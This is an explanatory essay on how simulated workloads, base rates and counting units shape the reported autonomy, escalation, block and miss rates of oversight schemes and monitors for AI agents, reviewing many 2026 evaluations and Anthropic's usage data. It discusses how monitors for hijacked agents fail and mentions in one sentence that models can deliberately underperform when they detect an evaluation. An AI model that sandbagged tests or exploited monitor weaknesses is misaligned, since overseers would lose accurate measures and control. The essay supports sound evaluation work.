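# What simulated workloads can and cannot show about oversight of AI agents

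## How the mix of tasks sets the reported rates

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools. The model proposes an action, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or making a payment, then receives the result and proposes the next action. An oversight scheme is a rule or system that determines which proposed actions run unattended, which wait for a person's decision, and which are refused. Developers often measure a scheme on simulated tasks, which they write themselves or generate with a program, and report the share of actions in each category. Those shares depend on both the scheme and the tasks the testers chose, so a reader who sees only the percentages cannot separate the two effects.

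For example, someone might ask an agent to get a refund from a hotel. The agent searches the mailbox for the booking, and the scheme allows the search. The agent then drafts a complaint and proposes to send it, so the scheme shows the person the draft and waits. Next, the agent finds a web form with fields for a passport scan and a card number. It proposes to upload both, and the scheme blocks the upload.

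Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a scheme like this. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, users write deny, ask and allow rules, and the software checks them in that order and applies the first match. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a person is asked about any action that matches neither a deny rule nor an allow rule. According to the paper, such schemes have three outcomes because people click "approve" by reflex when they get too many prompts, and the agent can do irreversible damage when they get too few. Some AI safety papers call such schemes control protocols.

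A workload is the set of tasks or actions used to measure a scheme, together with the share of each kind. People write the tasks in a synthetic workload or generate them with a program, whereas real traffic is recorded from actual use. The autonomy rate is the share of actions that run without being referred to a person, the escalation rate is the share that goes to a person, and the block rate is the share that the scheme refuses outright. The three rates add up to 100%.

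The miss rate and the false-block rate have smaller denominators. The miss rate is the share of *dangerous* actions that the scheme lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of *acceptable* actions that it refuses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for software that watches other AI systems, also defines its miss rate as undetected misbehavior divided by all misbehavior. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless behavior that is flagged, which can differ from a false-block rate because a flag may only summon a person rather than block the action.

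Settings can change whether an action counts as an escalation or a block, even when the agent does the same thing. In Claude Code's default mode, a call to a tool that nobody has yet approved triggers a prompt. In `dontAsk` mode, the software automatically denies the same call, so an escalation becomes a block.

### The weighted sum

Suppose a workload contains several kinds of task. Any rate over the whole workload is then a weighted sum:

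reported rate = sum over kinds of (that kind's share of the workload × the scheme's rate on that kind)

This is an identity, so it holds for every scheme and every workload. The table below shows how an invented scheme handles three kinds of action. The last two columns give its rates over two workloads, one split equally among the three kinds and one with 95% routine, 4.9% ambiguous and 0.1% dangerous actions.

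| Outcome | Routine | Ambiguous | Dangerous | Equal thirds | 95 / 4.9 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 97% | 30% | 5% | 44.0% | 93.6% |
| Escalate | 3% | 60% | 25% | 29.3% | 5.8% |
| Block | 0% | 10% | 70% | 26.7% | 0.6% |

For the autonomy rate in the lopsided workload, the sum is 0.95 × 97 + 0.049 × 30 + 0.001 × 5, or about 93.6. The scheme treats each kind of action the same way in both columns. Yet it seems disruptive on the even workload, where it interrupts its user at nearly a third of all steps, and barely noticeable on the lopsided one.

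The miss rate is 5% in both columns because it is calculated only from the dangerous actions. It also assumes that people stop everything the scheme sends them. If they approve one in five of the dangerous actions they see, the share that happens is 5% plus a fifth of the 25% sent to them, or 10%. The false-block rate can change with the workload. If all the ambiguous actions turn out to be acceptable, the scheme refuses 5% of acceptable actions in the even workload and about 0.5% in the lopsided one, because acceptable actions then include both routine and ambiguous ones, in different proportions in each workload.

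Small errors in the shares matter too. If ambiguous actions make up 10% of use instead of 4.9%, and routine actions fall by the same amount, the escalation rate rises from 5.8% to 8.7%. A change of about five points in a share that a developer may only have guessed therefore increases interruptions by half.

The mix can also decide which of two schemes looks better. A rival to the scheme in the table might run 90% of routine actions, 60% of ambiguous ones and 5% of dangerous ones. It would have a higher autonomy rate on equal thirds (51.7% against 44%) but a lower one on the lopsided workload (88.4% against 93.6%). Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Right Family, Wrong Skill*, a real comparison of methods for finding the right "skill", a package of instructions that an agent loads for a task. They tested the methods on several kinds of query, then changed the weight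 of one large kind while keeping the predictions the same. A simple method that combines keyword rankings led on their strictest measure when that kind had zero weight, but a neural reranking model led when it had half the weight or more.

Most published averages are not weighted to reflect real use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that several well-known language-model benchmarks weight their tasks roughly equally, and proposes using weights taken from deployment instead. That is the right correction for a single headline number, if the deployment weights are known. A table of the rates for each kind of task is more useful, because readers can apply their own weights.

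### How many flags are right

The base rate is how common dangerous actions are in a workload. It governs a quantity that reviewers feel directly, namely how often a flag turns out to be right. Write π for the base rate, t for the share of dangerous actions that a checker flags and f for the share of acceptable actions that it flags wrongly. Then

share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

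If a checker misses 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones, about 99% of its flags are right when half of the actions are dangerous. When only one action in a thousand is dangerous, about 8% are right. Out of 100,000 actions, the checker then flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so 90 of its 1,089 flags are right.

Even if the checker caught every dangerous action, the share of flags that are right would rise only slightly, to 9%. For half the flags to be right, the share of safe actions wrongly flagged would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is also what limits software that watches computer systems for break-ins.

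*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of software that looks for compromised or otherwise abnormal agents. A typical case is an agent redirected by instructions hidden in an email or web page. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

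Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own detectors at lower base rates. One of them scored 0.879 on the usual measure of ranking quality, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With attacks in 2% of sessions, 7.6% of its alerts were right, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the "hard negatives", harmless sessions that the benchmark includes because they are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts would be right if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all of them were hard negatives. Predicting the share of correct alerts therefore requires knowing the mix of harmless sessions as well as the base rate, and the false-block rate above also depends on that mix.

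Nobody knows the true base rate for most deployments, so researchers assume one, and their assumptions differ. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studied a detector of failed agent runs, set so that it wrongly flags 10% of successful runs. A quarter of its flags are right when 5% of runs fail, and 6% are right when 1% do. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which asks models to predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8%. No model it tested both caught at least 75% of the bad cases and was right in at least 70% of its flags. Assuming a base rate as high as 8% makes a monitor look more accurate. The invented checker from the earlier arithmetic would be right in 89% of its flags at that rate, but in only 8% of them at a base rate of one in a thousand. Figures for the accuracy of flags at base rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 8% are therefore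 not comparable in one ranking.

The base rate also changes how many of the actions escalated to the human reviewer are dangerous. The share is 28% in the table's even workload, compared with about one in 233 in the lopsided one.

### Actions, sessions and campaigns

If a scheme has a false-block rate of 1% per action and the actions are independent, a session of 100 actions has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing without a false block. The other 63% of sessions contain at least one. Both the 1% and the 63% describe the scheme correctly, and a report that gives only one of them leaves out something the user will notice.

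That figure depends heavily on the assumption that false blocks are independent. At the same rate of 1% per action, the false blocks could all fall in one session out of a hundred and block every action in it, or they could fall one to a session and affect every session. The share of sessions with a false block could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%, and finding it requires a count by session.

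Misses, by contrast, tend to be rarer when counted by session. Suppose that an attack takes three dangerous actions, that stopping any one of them stops the attack, and that the scheme misses each with a probability of 10%, independently. It then misses the whole attack once in a thousand times. Counting by session therefore tends to make a scheme look better at catching danger and worse at avoiding needless interruptions. The released rule for AlignmentCheck, one of the monitors that Abbasi and colleagues tested, flags a session as soon as it flags any step. Running on one open model, AlignmentCheck caught 84.7% of attacked sessions on one benchmark and wrongly flagged 22.1% of the others.

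*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 production systems that pause for a person's approval and found that most prompt on single commands or calls, so the natural unit to count in deployed products is usually small. A request that a user thinks of as one task may involve dozens of these commands or calls. Approvals can also carry over. A Claude Code user who answers the prompt for a shell command with "Yes, don't ask again" approves that command permanently for the project directory. The first use counts as an escalation, and the next fifty count as autonomous. Under the same rules and with the same commands, a test that starts every task in a fresh project will therefore report more escalations than a month's work in one project would.

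### What zero failures allow one to claim

A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the miss rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 trials with no misses, the miss rate could still be about 1%.

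Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Below that, the exact formula is better. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false signal across 20 components and gives the exact limit of 13.9%, where the rule would give 15%.

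For a miss rate, n counts only the dangerous actions. Ten thousand actions from the lopsided workload include about ten dangerous ones. If the scheme catches all ten, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 dangerous actions, which means someone would have to search about 300,000 actions from this workload to find them. In the even workload, 900 actions include 300 dangerous ones. This is a good reason to test on a mix that won't occur in real use, as long as nobody quotes its overall rates as a forecast.

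Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics to measure how strongly a test result favours one harm rate over another. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful answer, that result is 0.77 times as likely if the model does harm once in a thousand prompts as if it does harm once in two thousand. This is weak evidence, since a ratio of 1 would be none. At harm rates around one in a hundred, a few hundred clean prompts are strong evidence. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

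These limits assume independent trials, but tasks in a test set often have a common origin. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that programming tasks from one code repository share a codebase, which can move every model's results on those tasks together. Synthetic workloads are especially prone to this problem. If a program turns ten templates into 300 dangerous actions, and the scheme handles every variant of a template alike, the tester has really run ten trials, and the limit is 26% again, not 1%. Even within one experiment, the limit depends on the unit counted, as *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* shows. Counted by component, which is the basis for the protocol's safety claim, its record is 0 out of 20 and the limit is 13.9%. Counted by component within each test condition, its record is 0 out of 54 and the limit is 5.4%.

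The gap widens when an agent can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages, where testers have started the agent ten times at each stage and it has failed every time. They use that record to calculate how many attempts the agent can make with its chance of finishing the whole task still at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Their analytic bound allows 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but the limit is ten if the agent keeps every stage it has passed. Testers cannot tell from the forty failures which situation the deployed agent will be in.

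### Weights and changed behavior

A statistical limit, however tight, applies only to the workload it was calculated from. Kaur lists such a limit as one of three requirements. The other two are that the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment and that good results reflect a property that holds beyond the test items. A different workload can change a result in two ways, which call for different remedies.

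It can change the weights alone. The scheme does the same thing as before on each kind of action, and only the shares differ, as in the table. Arithmetic then corrects the result completely. Demographers do this when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one: they apply each country's rates by age to one standard population. Kitagawa's method of 1955, which Paglino, in *Estimating group-specific contributions to differences between demographic measures*, describes as a classic, splits the difference between two overall death rates into a part from the rates at each age and a part from the age composition. With shares w and rates r in the test, and w′ and r′ in use, the split is

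r′ total − r total = Σ (w′ − w)(r + r′)/2 + Σ (r′ − r)(w + w′)/2

where the first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of changed behavior.

The workload can also change the rates for each kind of action, because people, models or software act differently on the same kind of action. Suppose the invented scheme runs 94% of routine actions in real use, down from 97% in the test, and escalates 6%, up from 3%, while everything else stays the same. The autonomy rate goes from 44% on the even test to 90.8% in use. Kitagawa's formula attributes +48.7 points of that change to the mix and −1.9 to changed behavior. The behavior effect is small by comparison, but the escalation rate in use is 8.7%, while reweighting the test results would have forecast 5.8%. The user gets 50% more prompts than the developer promised, and no choice of weights would have predicted that increase from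 the test data.

Software can change in this way when its surroundings change. Abbasi and colleagues retested the detector with the 0.879 ranking score after hiding the tool names in the test sessions, so that it recognized none of them. Nothing else about the sessions or their mix changed. The share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19.2% to 65.7%.

A related problem in medicine is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, warn that when a test developed where a disease is common is used where it is rare, it will typically detect a smaller share of cases and wrongly flag a smaller share of healthy people. The formula for the share of flags that are right assumes that t and f stay fixed as π changes, but they change too when the spectrum effect occurs.

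A change in the mix of cases within a broad category can look like a change in behavior. Suppose the 5% miss rate in the table averages equal numbers of blatant dangerous actions, of which the scheme misses 1%, and subtle ones, of which it misses 9%. If nine in ten dangerous actions in real use are subtle, the miss rate is 8.2%. A tester who puts all dangerous actions in one category would think the scheme had got worse. Separating blatant from subtle actions would show that only their proportions had changed, and the tester could correct for that. Finer categories are therefore useful, but each needs enough examples to measure its miss rate, and the 3/n rule indicates how many.

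Refining the categories does not correct for a reviewer whose attention depends on the mix of tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss four times as large a share of the targets. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. A reviewer of agent actions who sees one dangerous action in every 233 escalations is in a similar position, so a test in which 28% of escalations are dangerous measures the performance of a more alert reviewer. Models raise a similar problem because, as Kaur notes, they can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation.

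A single workload, however large, cannot distinguish the two effects. Distinguishing them requires measuring the same kinds of action in a second workload where they occur in different proportions, and comparing the rates for each kind.

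## Evaluations in which the task generator fixes the answer

Several recent tests of agent oversight use a task generator, a program or person that writes the tasks and marks in advance which ones should go to a human. Whoever sets up the generator also chooses the mix of tasks, which directly determines some of the reported rates.

### A test with twelve questions

*Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) tests an agent that answers questions about UK financial rules. The agent can search the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, cite a provision, give an answer or hand the question to a qualified person. A supervisor, a set of fixed rules outside the model, blocks any answer that cites no provision and escalates the question.

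A program writes the questions from templates. Six templates produce questions that the agent should answer, such as a request to define a term. Another five produce questions that it should escalate: requests for tax structuring, a guarantee, a legal opinion or a prediction of what the regulator will do, and questions citing a provision that doesn't exist. The parameter `escalation_fraction` sets the share of questions that come from these five templates, and Sarkar sets it to 0.25. A perfect scheme would therefore escalate 25% of the questions, or 5% if the parameter were 0.05.

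The first test has 12 questions, three of which need escalation to a person. A deliberately simple agent escalates none of the three on its own and two with the supervisor's help, so its escalation recall, the share of those questions that reach a person, rises from 0 to 0.67. The unsafe-action rate, the share of all questions on which a guardrail violation reaches the user, falls from 0.33 to 0.08, or from four questions to one. One question changes recall by 33 percentage points and the unsafe-action rate by 8. The exact 95% confidence interval for two out of three is 9% to 99%. Part of the fall in unsafe actions is also nearly automatic, because the supervisor is meant to stop the violations that this rate counts.

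With the supervisor, the agent escalates three questions. Two of those escalations are right, and the third is one of the nine questions it should answer. If its escalation rate for each kind of question stayed the same with the parameter at 0.05, it would escalate 14% of questions, and only 24% of those escalations would be right.

Sarkar then ran a small language model twice on a set of eight questions, two of which need escalation. Both runs used the same code, questions and random seed, but on different rented machines. Recall was 1.0 in the first run and 0.5 in the second, and the share of tasks completed successfully was 0.25 and 0.12, a difference of one question in each case. Extra training on pairs of better and worse answers seemed to lower recall to 0.5 in the first run and raise it to 1.0 in the second. The supervisor did not intervene in either run, because the model cited a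 provision whenever it answered.

Sarkar presents this instability as the main finding and calls for larger test sets and repeated runs, which seems right. Measuring recall to within ten percentage points takes up to 96 questions that need escalation, or 384 questions in total if a quarter of them need it. But more questions from the same templates would improve the estimate only for those five kinds of request. A rule that recognized the templates' wording would have perfect recall on these questions and could still miss every other request that needs an expert. Sarkar wrote the templates without a compliance professional and says that real deployment would require expert labels.

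### Other tests and their task mix

In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) use five agents that process online orders. In the main test, a program injects violations, such as sending European customers' personal data to a US server, into 5% of operations. When Pathak and Jain varied this share, the escalation rate rose from 0.08% with violations in 0.1% of operations to 3.93% with violations in 10%.

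Escalation here means a more severe automatic response, on a scale from an alert to quarantine, and doesn't necessarily involve a person. The scheme also responds more severely to an agent with earlier violations, and the average response rose from level 1.0 to level 3.2, out of a maximum of 4. More frequent violations therefore changed how the scheme treated each one, which reweighting cannot correct. The prevention rates from the same experiment, which fell from 99.92% to 95.83%, are harder to interpret. Pathak and Jain define the prevention rate as the share of violations prevented, but the lowest setting had at most ten violations, and no share of so few can equal 99.92%.

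In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) report 95% accuracy and no false escalations for agents that check a list of rules before acting. They wrote four scenarios about a supermarket supply chain and ran each one ten times with different wording. Two scenarios require a person's approval: a $45,000 purchase order, which exceeds the $10,000 limit, and a change of supplier during a disruption. Half the runs should therefore have ended in an escalation, and 19 of the 40 did. The agents missed one required escalation and made one mistake about an unverified supplier.

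The agents made no false escalations in the 20 runs that didn't require a person. These runs are rewordings of two scenarios, and even if they were independent, the true false-escalation rate could be as high as 13.9%. Bandara and colleagues nevertheless conclude that managers would receive escalations only when warranted, which would avoid alert fatigue. If 2% of real actions needed approval and the agents wrongly escalated 5% of the rest, only 29% of escalations in use would be warranted, even if the agents escalated every action that needed approval. Agents with that 5% error rate would have a 36% chance of making no false escalations in 20 independent runs.

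*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a classifier that reads a task description and grants the agent only the permissions it predicts the task will need, such as reading a database. A language model wrote 600 tasks based on the policy of an invented company, and 100 of them form the test set. Noyan calls a task "auto-handled" if the classifier grants every permission the task needs. Across six settings, the auto-handled rate is 73–84% for a small model trained for the purpose and 78–90% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

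All the tasks are legitimate, so a classifier that granted every permission to everyone would score 100%, just as a perfect one would. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the excess permissions. Haiku's risk-weighted excess is more than four times as large at the setting where it scores 90% as at the setting where it scores 78%. No setting of either model met the standard Noyan had fixed in advance, which required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and a precision of at least 0.90.

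The invented policy also affected the results in less obvious ways. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes revising the policy and tasks together until conflicts with departments' permission limits fell from 46 to 3. A real company would probably have more of these conflicts. Noyan also took three rules against risky combinations of permissions from the same policy. Adding them to the trained classifier blocked no further legitimate tasks, which Noyan attributes to agreement between the rules and the classifier, since both were based on that policy. Without the classifier, the rules blocked 57 of the 600 tasks, or 9.5%. They blocked 31% of tasks in the Data and Analytics department and none in three others. If Data and Analytics made up 50% of the tasks instead of 15%, and the other departments' shares shrank in proportion, the rules would block 18.4% of tasks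 overall.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) consists of tasks that all require asking a person a question. Annotators took programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. They kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking. They also selected tasks that the best models solve about 85% of the time with full information, so the reported full-information scores of 86–91% on database tasks largely reflect that selection. The drop from those scores is more informative. When the models had to decide for themselves when to ask, the best passed 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the software tasks. The benchmark penalizes irrelevant questions but has no task on which asking nothing is correct.

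A script can determine a count as well as a rate. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) replays 42 scripted cases, in which its scheme finds 15 approvals that later events had made invalid. The comparison system never rechecks an approval, so it could not have found any.

In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) instead used 537 real tasks, collected over four weeks from a platform that chain businesses use to manage their operations. Pan and Hou's software ran 54.7% of the tasks with light review, 30.4% with a second model checking the plan, and 14.9% with a further check of the result. About 3.4% of the tasks started in the wrong tier. About 8.2%, or 44, moved to a higher tier during execution, for example because the agent chose a tool that changes data. Moving up a tier adds checks by other models, so 8.2% is not the share of tasks referred to a person.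 *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also uses "escalate" broadly, to mean referral to a person, a more authorized agent or an external workflow.

Pan and Hou did not choose the mix of tasks, but it reflects only one platform's customers. The tiers cut the average cost by 58% compared with full review of every task. That saving depends on more than half the tasks needing only light review, so a company whose agents mostly make bulk changes would save less.

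| Evaluation | Who wrote the tasks | Number | Who set the correct answers | Share that should be escalated | Rate that depends on this share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar | A program using the author's templates | 12 and 8 | The author, through the templates | 25% | Escalation rate: 25% if perfect |
| Pathak and Jain, main test | A program | 5,000 operations | The program that injects violations | 5% contain violations | Escalation rate |
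| Bandara and colleagues | The researchers | 4 scenarios, 40 runs | The researchers' rules | 50% | Escalation rate: 47.5% observed |
| Noyan | A language model | 600, with 100 for testing | A language model, with a human check of 60 | 0% | Auto-handled rate: 100% if perfect |
| Trinh and colleagues | Annotators adapting existing tasks | 300 | The annotators | 100% | Pass rate without asking: near zero |
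| Pan and Hou | The platform's users | 537 | A risk score tuned on 120 expert-labeled tasks | Not set in advance | Shares in each tier, which follow the users' requests |

### Tasks from a purchasing log

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, build a simulated agent from records of a multinational company's purchasing. The log contains 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, such as recording a delivery or clearing an invoice. Pal and Bhattacharya sort the situations in the log into 668 states, according to the latest step, the type of item, the invoice-checking procedure, the amount of money, and whether a person or software acted. For each state, they count how often each possible next step followed. The simulated agent takes the most common one unless an escalation gate sends the decision to a person. The gate's rule for a state s is:

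escalate if N(s) < 50, or H(s) > h, or w(s) > 0.6

N(s) is the number of times the state occurs in the records, and the gate escalates states with a low count because they are unfamiliar. The score w(s) runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the logarithm of the average amount of money involved. H(s) is the entropy of the next step, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of times each step followed. It is 0 bits if the same step always follows and 2 bits if four steps are equally common. The threshold h sets how much variation in the next step the gate allows.

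With the entropy threshold h at 2 bits, 72.2% of steps run without a person, but only 49.6% of cases run entirely without one. At 1.5 bits, these shares fall to 53.3% and 7.1%. The share of whole cases falls so sharply because many cases pass through the same few states. In the most recent fifth of the cases, 33 states with an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits account for only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases reach at least one of them. The autonomy rate therefore depends on the researchers' choices even when the log is real.

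Pal and Bhattacharya built the agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the remaining 50,347. At a threshold of 2 bits, it matched the recorded step in 63.7% of the decisions it made itself. It needed no person in 42.3% of cases, and in 16.1% it also matched the record at every step.

The log fixes how often each situation occurs, including the loops and exceptions that someone inventing tasks might leave out. It cannot show how a language-model agent would act in those situations. The agent might take a step that no employee took, and the log doesn't record what would happen next. The test returns to the recorded path after every mismatch, so the simulated agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because several next steps may be acceptable or the employee may have chosen badly.

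Escalation rates on identical cases can differ greatly between models. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models decisions from recorded data, including hotel bookings and loan applications. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. That accuracy was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for its smaller relative, GPT-5-nano. At 75% accuracy, GPT-5-mini would therefore usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. The mix of cases in recorded data can also be artificial. For the loan decisions, they drew 10,000 accepted and 10,000 rejected applications from about 2.26 million, so an overall rate on that sample reflects the even split they chose.

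### Why researchers generate tasks

Pal and Bhattacharya had to treat the next recorded step as correct because nobody had marked the right one. With generated tasks, the tester knows the intended answer before the agent starts, which makes scoring easy and consistent. That answer still depends on the judgment used to choose it, so Noyan separated writing the tasks from labeling the permissions. In a human review of 60 tasks, agreement with the labels was almost perfect after the disputed cases were discussed.

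Generators can also produce rare situations on demand, so testers can avoid a long search through recorded actions. Pathak and Jain's program produced 250 violations in 5,000 operations. A company may have no record of its agent sending personal data abroad, and it shouldn't have to wait for a real incident to test whether its oversight scheme would stop one.

Privacy is another reason, because recorded tasks can contain customers' emails, medical details or payment data, which a company often can't publish. Sarkar used public regulations. Noyan used an invented company and could therefore release the whole dataset for others to check and reuse.

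Generated tasks also make a test easier to repeat. Trinh and colleagues replace the person whom the agent questions with a fixed language model, which returns a stored answer if the question concerns one of the missing facts and "irrelevant question" otherwise. A real colleague might answer the same question differently on another day. Identical tasks can still produce different results, as they did in Sarkar's two runs, but Sarkar could rule out the questions as the cause because they were the same in both.

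Schemes or models can also be compared fairly on identical tasks, whether the tasks are generated or recorded. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on the same 750 clinical-audit cases. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. If two hospitals had each tested one system on their own cases, differences between the cases might have explained this gap.

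A fair comparison still requires giving the schemes access to the same information. Pathak and Jain's scheme prevented 98.3% of violations, compared with 78.8% for a rival that checks each agent separately. They tested both schemes on the same violations but did not give the rival the data that traces information from one agent to the next. Some violations are visible only in that data, so the gap depends partly on how many of them the generator produces.

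### When a ranking survives a new mix

Suppose that a developer is choosing between two invented schemes. Scheme A handles 98% of routine tasks correctly and escalates 70% of the tasks that need a person. Scheme B interrupts more often, so it handles only 90% of routine tasks correctly, but it escalates 95% of the tasks that need a person. Weighting these rates by the mix gives the share of all tasks that each scheme handles correctly:

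| Share of tasks that need a person | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.6% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 92.5% |

A leads by 8 points on routine tasks and B leads by 25 points on tasks that need a person, so the ranking reverses when 8/(8 + 25), or about 24%, of tasks need a person. A tester who set `escalation_fraction` to 0.20 would find A ahead, and one who set it to 0.25 would find B slightly ahead, although neither scheme had changed. If A were at least as good as B on both kinds of task, it would not fall behind at any mix, though the size of its lead would still vary. Even that result would no longer be guaranteed if either scheme's rates on each kind of task changed in real use.

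The table also counts a needless interruption and a missed escalation as equally bad. If a missed escalation is 20 times as bad, A is the better choice only when fewer than about 1.6% of tasks need a person.

In Trinh and colleagues' results, which model asks better questions depends on the kind of work. On database tasks, 54.3% of the questions from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were relevant to a missing fact, compared with 35.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On software tasks, Opus fell to 26.3% and Gemini rose to 47.5%. However, Opus completed more tasks of both kinds (39.3% against 35.3% of the database tasks, and 9.4% against 5.3% of the software tasks), so it would complete more tasks at any mix of the two if those rates held. Each lead is only about six tasks out of 150, so a repeat with new tasks of the same kinds could still reverse the ranking.

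## What agents do in recorded use

To correct a simulated rate for its mix of tasks, a developer has to know the mix in real use. The companies that run the models own most of the records of that use, and some have begun to publish summaries.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single action by an agent. The calls came through the company's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its Claude models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field for more than a few percent. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way.

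The 73% covers calls with any form of human involvement, whether or not a scheme stopped the action and asked, so it is not an escalation rate, and the other 27% is not an autonomy rate. Many of the calls in the 73% probably ran without anyone being asked about them.

Claude itself produced these labels. For each call, it read the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, then judged whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. It also scored the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. Its researchers checked the labels against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading customers' records.

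In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for example when the agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures can also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work later in software that Anthropic can't see.

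Labeling errors could distort the 0.8% more, because irreversible calls are so rare. Suppose the labeler catches a share t of irreversible calls and wrongly marks a share f of reversible ones. The true share is then

true share = (observed share − f) / (t − f)

If the labeler flagged 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary calls, the true share would be 0.34%. If it flagged 90% of real cases and no ordinary calls, the true share would be 0.89%. These error rates are invented, but they show that most of the 0.8% could be labeling mistakes even if the labeler wrongly flagged only one ordinary call in 200.

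Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. If a coding agent makes 100 calls per task, a customer-service agent makes five, and each handles half the tasks, coding accounts for 95% of the calls. Anthropic had no reliable way to link API calls into sessions, so it couldn't determine whether the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls came from many tasks or a few.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A test made up entirely of hard tasks therefore resembles the part of real use in which people are least involved.

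### Supervision in Claude Code

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, because it runs the product. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

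Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other factors could also contribute. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing that setting once they knew the product. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

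The overall rate of auto-approval depends on the mix of new and experienced users. If new users auto-approve in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, the overall rate is 34% when new users account for 30% of sessions and 28% when they account for 60%. Growth alone can therefore make a product look more closely supervised. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and its longest turns became somewhat shorter over roughly the same period. Anthropic suspects that the new users are part of the reason.

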